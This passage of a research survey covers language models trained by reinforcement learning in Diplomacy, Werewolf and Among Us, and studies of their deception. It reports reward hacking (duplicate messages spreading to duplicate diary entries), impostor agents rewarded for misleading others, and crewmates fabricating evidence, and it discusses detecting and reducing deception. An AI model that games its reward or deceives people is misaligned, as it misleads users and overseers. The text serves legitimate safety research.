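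All eight tactics correlated modestly with gaining supply centres in the same year, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres. However, the number of sentences a player wrote had a correlation of at least 0.83 with every tactic, so it is hard to separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of talking more. Players who are doing well may also have more allies to talk to.

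Li and colleagues then gave three models the board and the human conversation from each of 1,000 negotiation phases and had them write the next reply. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A smaller Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. None of the models matched people in expressing personal thoughts or reassuring their partners.

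Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages, all from phases when the player's centre count rose, brought the models closer to the human mix. Li and colleagues did not have the fine-tuned models play Diplomacy, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning would make the models win more or be better partners.

### Reinforcement learning on whole games

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Duffy and colleagues' software to train a language model on full-press Diplomacy, rather than only prompting it. They trained a small LoRA adapter for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, instead of training the whole network. The model calls tools to view the board, list legal orders, send messages, write diary entries, submit orders and end the phase.

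They used GRPO, the same basic algorithm that Piche and colleagues used for naive training. Each of the 25 training steps in a run had 128 games, in eight groups of 16. Games in the same group shared a random seed for the other players. A game's advantage is its total reward minus the average of its group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

If the games in a group average 3 and one earns 5, that game has an advantage of 2, and the update makes everything the model wrote in it more likely. A game record is about 50,000 tokens long, but the whole game shares one advantage, so a clever alliance and a pointless message get equal credit. By contrast, Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split gave each round its own advantage.

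Yan and colleagues analysed two runs totalling 6,400 games and put the overall training cost at about $30,000. They don't name the opponents. *Diplomacy RL*, a model card from Good Start Labs, the company that helped to build the software, describes an adapter for the same family of model. That adapter was also trained with GRPO for 25 steps, and it played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast. If Yan and colleagues used the same set-up, only one of the seven players was learning, and it was learning to do well against Grok-4-fast in particular.

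### What the reward encourages

The reward has five parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1.0 or −1.0 |
| Each centre above the starting number | +0.2 |
| Each message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Each message in a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| Each malformed tool call | −0.1 |

A centre adds the same reward whether it was unowned or belonged to an ally who trusted the model. Breaking a promise carries no direct penalty, and affects the reward only if it causes the model to lose centres, or fail to gain them, before the game ends. The games last only ten phases, and a year has at least three (spring, autumn and winter), so play stops by the spring of the fourth year. A betrayal in the third year may gain a centre at once, while most of the retaliation would come after the model has stopped receiving reward.

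The reward gives players some incentive to cooperate in the opening, because neighbours can both earn points from the twelve unowned centres before anyone has to lose a centre.

The reward for each message is small but easy to collect. Sending fifty messages earns as much as capturing a centre, not counting the position bonus. A model that sent 25 messages in each of seven movement phases would receive a total message reward of 3.5, whether the messages were honest, false or copies of each other.

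Unlike the training of Diplodocus and of the agents in Trust-and-Split, these runs also had no penalty for departing from the original model.

### One run improved and one did not

The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth step, after which one kept improving and the other levelled off. Yan and colleagues traced the early difference to one skill, correctly using the tool that ends a phase. The successful model began to learn this around the sixth step, and the other never did.

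The clearest known difference between success and failure was therefore unrelated to negotiation. Similarly, Liao and colleagues had found that self-play in Deal or No Deal mostly taught GPT-3.5 to finish games properly. Yan and colleagues did not test their trained Diplomacy model against new opponents or people, so it is unclear how much of its improvement came from better strategy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes this as a general problem in training negotiators, since the reward has to cover both following the protocol and getting a good result.

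The successful model also learned to exploit the reward for messages by sending duplicates. It then began to write duplicate diary entries, even though these earned no reward. Yan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. GRPO's credit assignment may have contributed. If games with many duplicate messages scored well, the update would have reinforced any duplicate diary entries in those games too.

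### Behaviours that grew with training

Yan and colleagues used two methods to find out what else changed during training. In the first, they ran the games through a different model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They then looked for features that became more or less common over training. In the second, language models summarized the games and proposed hypotheses about how the player's behaviour had changed.

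The researchers then showed language-model judges two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if knowing it made the judges significantly more accurate. Hypotheses from groups of related features passed in 26 of 29 cases, those from single features in 9 of 20, and those from summaries in 3 of 14.

The well-supported changes were mostly stylistic. The model increasingly wrote like an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon, divided the map into "my" and "your" areas, and switched into other languages. None of these changes shows that it became better at forming alliances or more willing to break them.

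One summary-based hypothesis, that the model increasingly proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, was not supported (p = 0.65). In a separate test with 32 volunteers, people who saw a similar hypothesis about growing deception did worse at telling early excerpts from late ones, though each hypothesis received only about 15 answers. A 250-token excerpt will rarely contain both a pact and the attack that follows, so these tests could easily miss real deception. Comparing promises with orders at each stage of training, as Duffy and colleagues did for untrained models, would test for deception more directly.

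Yan and colleagues also described ten of the behaviours that had become more common, with examples, in the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which is consistent with 20 games per condition, but they describe only ten games per condition. With ten games, the p-value would be just above 0.05 if the published margins are standard deviations. The prompt combined coalition building, ultimatums, hostility to Germany and seven other behaviours, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

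Good Start Labs, the company behind these projects, also has a commercial interest in the results. Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) describes it as a producer of reinforcement learning data for AI developers. In a later Every newsletter, the head of Good Start Labs claims that training Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy improved its results on customer-support and industrial-operations benchmarks. Even if this is true, it wouldn't show that the model had learned to cooperate.

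### Untested methods and newer models

The training runs that Yan and colleagues analysed resemble the naive training that made language models greedy in smaller games, in that they did not include opponent shaping, contracts or prosocial rewards. They therefore can't show whether any of these remedies would work in Diplomacy. As of October 2026, no published training run appears to have used any of them in full-press Diplomacy.

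Prosocial rewards would make more sense in *Welfare Diplomacy*, where the players' total score can rise. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) reuses that game, but to test machine translation. Its games last four years, with five rounds of messages per phase.

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, together with a collection of reusable skills, on several games including Diplomacy. It tests the model against GPT-5.4 and reports results separately for each power the model played, which avoids the uncertainty of testing only France.

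Models from 2026 have also played related games without special training. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war and can make binding offers to each other. They accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefires. The scoring can make refusing peace the better choice, since a win is worth 3 points and peace is worth 1 to each side. If a loss is worth nothing and every war has a winner, at least one side always has a better than one-in-three chance of winning, so it can expect more than 1 point from fighting on and should refuse peace.

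*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer to Diplomacy, with seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 playing a variant set in ancient China. Each copy has a different historical persona in its prompt, so differences in their play may reflect the personas as much as the model. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) uses the newest models in this line of work, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They make predictions from records of human Diplomacy games, most of them without messages, but do not play or negotiate.

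## Learning to deceive and to detect deception

A Diplomacy player can do well while telling few lies, but hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us require some players to deceive. A small group knows who is on which side and the larger group doesn't, so the minority has to pass as part of the majority.

### Whom to trust

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Werewolf for seven players, who can be people or agents. Two are werewolves, and the villagers' side has a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. During the day, everyone talks and then votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers win by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win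 once there are as many of them as other players.

One mistaken vote can decide the game. If the werewolves kill somebody on the first night, four villagers and two werewolves remain. If the villagers then vote out one of their own, the next kill leaves two villagers and two werewolves.

In Among Us, the players also move around a map. Crewmates carry out tasks while one or more impostors try to kill them unseen, and a discussion starts when a player reports a body. Players can therefore compare each other's claims with what they saw.

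Cooperation poses a different problem here than in a social dilemma. The two sides have opposed goals, so no agreement between them could leave both better off. Villagers share a goal, but they don't know who the other villagers are. Tit-for-tat is little help, because a werewolf can gain the villagers' trust by voting with them for a round. Claims are cheap talk, since a werewolf can announce that it is the Seer as easily as the real Seer can. They still carry some information, because if two players claim to be the only Seer, at least one is lying.

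### A learned choice among proposed statements

Language models can reason correctly about a game and still play it predictably. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then make a move. In all 100 games it concluded that it should choose at random, but it picked Rock too often, so an opponent could gain an advantage by always playing Paper. Similarly, a werewolf agent built on a language model tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit by always protecting that player.

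To correct this, the researchers left the wording to the language model and trained a separate policy to make the choice:

1. The language model sorts what the player has seen and heard into facts, likely truths and likely deceptions. It also guesses every other player's role and rates their reliability from 1 to 10.
2. It proposes several actions. For speeches, it writes one candidate at a time, and the prompt asks for a different strategy each time.
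3. A small network chooses one candidate, using numerical encodings of the situation, the player's role and the candidates. Reinforcement learning trains this network and leaves the language model unchanged.

He and colleagues had also separated strategy from wording in bargaining over items, but their agent chose from a fixed set of codes. Here the network chooses among statements that the language model generates during the game. The network trains with earlier versions of itself and with language-model agents that follow six preset styles.

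The trained agents spread their first-night kills almost evenly. When two players claimed to be the Seer, a villager without the learned policy abstained 69% of the time, while the trained villager abstained much less often. In a tournament against four other kinds of language-model agent, with 100 games for each pairing of villagers and werewolves, the trained agents had the highest win rate against every opponent, both as villagers and as werewolves.

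Generating several candidate actions helped only when the learned policy chose among them. In games with copies of the full agent, an agent using the policy won 30% of games as a villager and 70% as a werewolf. When the language model chose among its own candidates, the agent won 23% and 61%, about the same as when the model proposed a single action (22% and 61%).

Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people. The table shows how often one player won when the other six were human. The people knew which players were agents.

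| Player | As a villager | As a werewolf | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the learned policy | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Full agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

The full agent matched people although it had never trained with them, a good result on the fourth test set out at the start. But the margins of error are 5 to 8 percentage points, so its lead over the plain language model is uncertain. One player among seven also has limited influence on who wins.

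### Rewarding what listeners come to believe

A win or loss at the end of a game gives an agent little information about which of its messages helped. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) adds feedback after every message. Its version of Among Us has four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms. The agents are copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they receive the game as text. Crewmates get 1 if they finish their tasks or eject the impostor, and −1 if the impostor wins.

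Between messages, the software asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for. If $q$ is the true impostor and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has observed, the training for listening minimizes

$$-\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

A crewmate that gives the true impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39. At 0.8 the loss is about 0.22.

Training agents to speak uses the same beliefs. Let $B$ be the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. The speaker's reward is the change in $B$ after its message. If three crewmates' probabilities go from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, then $B$ rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6.

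For the impostor, the sign of the reward is reversed, so it earns a reward for messages that move the crewmates' beliefs away from the truth. This rewards deception directly, whereas the earlier influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues rewarded any change in a listener's behaviour, whether the message was true or false.

The untrained models, including a version with 7 billion parameters, won less than 20% of games as crewmates. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did better but ended up voting almost at random. Agents trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of this improvement came from training the agents to listen. The speaking reward added comparatively little, and agents trained without it still often shared their suspicions.

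The researchers then trained impostors against the crewmates, and crewmates against those impostors, over several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run. Impostors learned to imitate how crewmates talk and to accuse someone else, which sometimes worked on crewmates who had not seen the murder.

Crewmates that all learned together also learned to stay silent in discussions and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. This strategy nearly always won at first, but it would fail if the impostor knew about it or a crewmate didn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. Their win rates come from games between models, so they don't show how well the crewmates would work with people.

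The crewmates also often lied, making up evidence to persuade the others to vote for the real impostor. The speaking reward depends on whether listeners end up with a true belief, and a false statement can produce one. By the definition used here, a crewmate that invents a sighting of the real impostor is lying, but it hasn't deceived anyone about who the impostor is.

The method needs a known answer for the listeners to predict, which the game's software can supply. Diplomacy has no single hidden fact like this. Players could perhaps predict each other's next orders instead, since everyone sees these at the end of the turn.

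### Learning from acceptable and unacceptable moves

Unlike Sarkar's method, which needs no record of human play, MaKTO starts from human expertise (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-agent KTO*). It plays nine-player Werewolf, with three werewolves and six villagers, including a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. Seventeen experienced players supplied 331 games and wrote down the reasoning behind their decisions. A 72-billion-parameter language model first learned to imitate this material, along with the game's jargon and strategy guides.

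The model then played in groups that mixed several other models, with roles assigned at random. The researchers marked individual responses as desirable or unacceptable in three ways:

- Rules of thumb judge night actions and votes. For a werewolf, attacking a player with a special role is desirable and attacking nobody is unacceptable.
- Votes judge speeches. If the others vote a player out, that player's speech probably failed.
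- GPT-4o checks speeches for contradictions and conflicts with the facts of the game.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses responses labeled desirable or unacceptable, and makes the desirable ones more likely and the unacceptable ones less likely. It doesn't need pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, which would be hard to obtain because each situation in a conversation occurs only once. The labels also give finer feedback than the game's final result, since a good player can lose because of teammates.

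The vote criterion penalizes a werewolf's lie only if it fails to keep the werewolf in the game. GPT-4o's check probably discourages clumsy lies about public events more than plausible lies about hidden roles.

MaKTO won an average of 61% of its games in a tournament between models. The average includes 50% against itself and 88% against GPT-4o-mini, the weakest opponent. MaKTO won 65% against GPT-4o and 62% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 53% against an agent that combined a language model with a separately trained policy and 51% against a smaller model trained only to imitate people. With 100 games per pairing, the last two results are statistically indistinguishable from an even match.

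A team of MaKTO agents won 12 of 20 games against a team of very experienced people. If the two teams were equally good, MaKTO would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time. In 30 games with mixed teams, MaKTO won 62%, compared with an average of 54% for the people.

Ye and colleagues also asked the human players to judge whether each of the other players was a person or an AI. They were right 48.9% of the time about MaKTO and 76.6% of the time about GPT-4o. Imitation accounts for most of this difference, because they were right only 53.0% of the time about the 72-billion-parameter model even before KTO.

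Training with varied partners also helped. Strategies learned through imitation or self-play alone tended to become rigid. One such model performed well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one or more than three did. Xu's agents had won 30% of their games as villagers after training with a mixed population, compared with 26% after self-play.

Win rates are a crude measure of any one player's ability to deceive or detect deception. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers and contributing nothing. They instead asked language models what the best player on the winning side did at key moments in televised human games. About half the models scored below 0.50, with clear weaknesses in reasoning about deception. However, this measure can mark a good move as wrong because the human player chose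 another. Some failures are still hard to dispute. In one game they describe, the Witch believed a werewolf's false claim to have been attacked in the night, even though she had saved the real victim.

### What agents do when they deceive

Two 2026 studies of Among Us disagree about how language models mislead. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text games using Llama 3.2 without special training. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a three-dimensional version in Minecraft, where models that process images and text can also deceive through their actions. The table shows the mix of deceptive messages in each study. The second column is based on total counts from 192 of the Minecraft games.

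| Type of deceptive message | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 2.2% | 92% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 7% |
| Unclassified or missing | 6.0% | – |

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. In the text games, equivocation covers any vague answer that misleads, such as a player admitting to being near a room but claiming not to have really seen what happened. Ahn and colleagues count hedged speech as concealment. Counting it as equivocation instead would raise equivocation's share only to about 8%, so definitions can't explain most of the gap. The models also differed, and half of the impostor set-ups in the Minecraft games included instructions with worked examples of deception.

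The labels in the text games may also be unreliable. Google's Gemini assigned them, and its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 messages. If about 2% of messages are outright lies, that sample would contain about one, too few to show whether Gemini labels lies reliably. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no murder to hide, so some of it may just be how Llama 3.2 talks.

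In the text games, deception had no clear connection with winning. The mix of types was almost the same in games won and lost, and the number of deceptive messages didn't predict the result. Deception increased with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But a game with more ejections also has more meetings, and therefore more messages of every kind.

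In Minecraft, actions had a stronger connection with winning than words did. Ahn and colleagues defined 23 kinds of deceptive act and measured how the number of each correlated with an impostor win:

| Act | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|
| Killing when no witness is near | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | +0.41 |
| Not reporting a body | +0.27 |
| Accusing the accuser | +0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | −0.02 |
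| Pretending to do a task | −0.07 |

Impostors usually win by killing crewmates, so the number of unseen kills will correlate with victory whether or not the secrecy helps. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these acts may reflect general skill at the game. They also compared 12 models in 1,152 further games and found that the three best impostors pretended to do tasks 6.6 times as often as the three worst. But this finding covers only six models, and pretending was almost unrelated to winning in the earlier games.

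These agents also relied on a full map with other players' last known positions. When impostors had only their own view, they made no kills in ten games.

### Recognizing a trap from its payoffs

A listener who can't detect a lie from its wording may be able to detect it from what the speaker would gain. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Diplomacy. Its detector, CTRL-D, finds messages in which one player asks another to make a particular move and translates them into orders. It then uses Cicero's estimates of future reward to compare the outcomes if the proposer is honest and if the offer is a trap.

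Suppose Austria proposes a joint attack to Italy. Let $\hat a_I$ and $\hat a_A$ be the orders in the proposal, $a_I$ what Italy would otherwise do, and $a_A$ what Austria might do instead of keeping its word. The detector calculates three quantities:

$$\text{Bait} = u_I(\hat a_I, \hat a_A) - u_I(a_I, \hat a_A)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_I(\hat a_I, \hat a_A) - u_I(\hat a_I, a_A)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_A(\hat a_I, a_A) - u_A(a_I, a_A)$$

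Bait is what Italy gains by accepting Austria's proposal if Austria is honest. Switch is what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria betrays it. Edge is what Austria gains from Italy's acceptance if Austria was already planning the betrayal.

For example, suppose Italy expects a score of 0.26 if both follow the proposal, 0.20 if only Austria does, and 0.12 if only Italy does. The bait is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, and the switch is 0.26 − 0.12 = 0.14. If betrayal is worth 0.27 to Austria when Italy accepts and 0.18 when it doesn't, the edge is 0.09. All three are positive, so Italy has reason to accept but would lose out if Austria broke its word, and Austria would gain from deceiving it. A small network is used to determine whether to flag the message, based on these numbers and an encoding of the message.

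The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from human games. The senders had marked 80 of the messages as lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that CTRL-D flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing proposals with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
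| Earlier text-based classifier | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |

CTRL-D flagged about 20 messages and was wrong about one. Llama, judging messages directly, flagged nearly half of everything. Its precision was barely above the 0.08 that random flagging would achieve. (It is a small model, and a current one might do much better.)

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted high recall, so that players would stop and think about suspicious offers, but CTRL-D missed three quarters of the lies. Of the 61 it missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could translate into orders. CTRL-D cannot calculate a payoff for a false excuse or a show of loyalty. Correcting the translations by hand raised recall only to 0.300.

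On a second, much larger collection of games, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so reviewers compared the senders' proposals with their final orders. This comparison measures broken commitments, and recall can't be calculated from it.

The payoffs show that a lie would be profitable, but not that the speaker is lying. In the one false alarm from the first test, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. A deceiver could use the same calculation to find which proposals would be worth making in bad faith.

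### Training deception up and down

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, studied deception in conversations outside hidden-role games. A seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain in Deal or No Deal.

Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth the listener ends up. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs about a set of facts before and after the conversation. If $\phi$ is the list of true values, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the beliefs at the start and end, and the speaker sent $n$ messages, the score is

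$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0\rVert_1\right)$$

The double bars mean the sum of the errors over all the facts. Suppose a house has neither a garage nor a garden, and the buyer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, for a total error of 1.0. After two messages from the seller, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, for a total error of 1.3. The score is 0.3/2, or 0.15. The measure can detect a misleading remark that is literally true, and it correlated more strongly with people's ratings of 60 dialogues than counts of false statements did (0.79 against 0.61).

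The effect of instruction tuning varied by task. On the published 0-to-1 scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 when selling a house but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when giving nutrition advice. Making a model more helpful and capable may make it better at selling, including in ways that mislead the buyer.

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the house task in several ways.

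| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for reward and against deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Training for reward alone hardly changed how much the seller deceived the buyer, but this is weak evidence that such training is safe. The seller's reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so it may not have discovered that misleading the buyer increases reward. In Trust-and-Split, the naive learner did raise its reward against a trusting partner, and it learned to make false claims.

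The evidence that training can reduce deception is stronger. PPO lowered the deception score to 0.11, 78% below the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as insignificant, though the average reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Imitating filtered dialogues reduced deception less but kept the reward at 0.52, so a model can become less deceptive without losing much reward.

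The penalty and the test used the same measure, so the model may partly have learned to get good scores from the program that estimates the listener's beliefs. The test also covered only new conversations about houses, so it doesn't show whether the model would be more honest when giving advice or bargaining.

### Bluffing within the rules

People who play Werewolf or poker agree to a game in which others may mislead them, and few would call a good bluffer dishonest. Xu and colleagues defend their agents in a similar way. They say that their human participants signed a consent form warning of dishonest statements, that the agents work only in a text version of Werewolf, and that the same skills could help people recognize manipulation. Ahn and colleagues describe what they measured as "game-bounded" and leave open whether it applies to ordinary human interaction.

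A model trained to play a werewolf may learn to lie whenever lying is useful, rather than only when the rules allow it, because the lies rewarded in training are both useful and permitted. Sarkar and colleagues regard their crewmates' invented evidence as potentially dangerous outside the game. The crewmates learned to say whatever was most convincing, even though their side was trying to find the truth.

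The risk probably depends on which part of the system the training changes. In Xu's design, reinforcement learning trains only the small network that picks among candidates, and removing that network leaves the language model unchanged. Sarkar's method and MaKTO change the language model itself, so anything they teach it could appear in other tasks. The model that learned to send duplicate messages in Diplomacy also began writing duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward, so learned behavior can spread at least to closely related actions.

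A direct test would be to train a model on a hidden-role game and then compare its honesty with the original model's, perhaps measured by belief misalignment, in tasks such as selling a house, where the buyer hasn't agreed to be misled. The training could also include conversations in which lying would help the model but is penalized, as in the PPO experiment, to test whether a model can learn to bluff only where the rules allow it.
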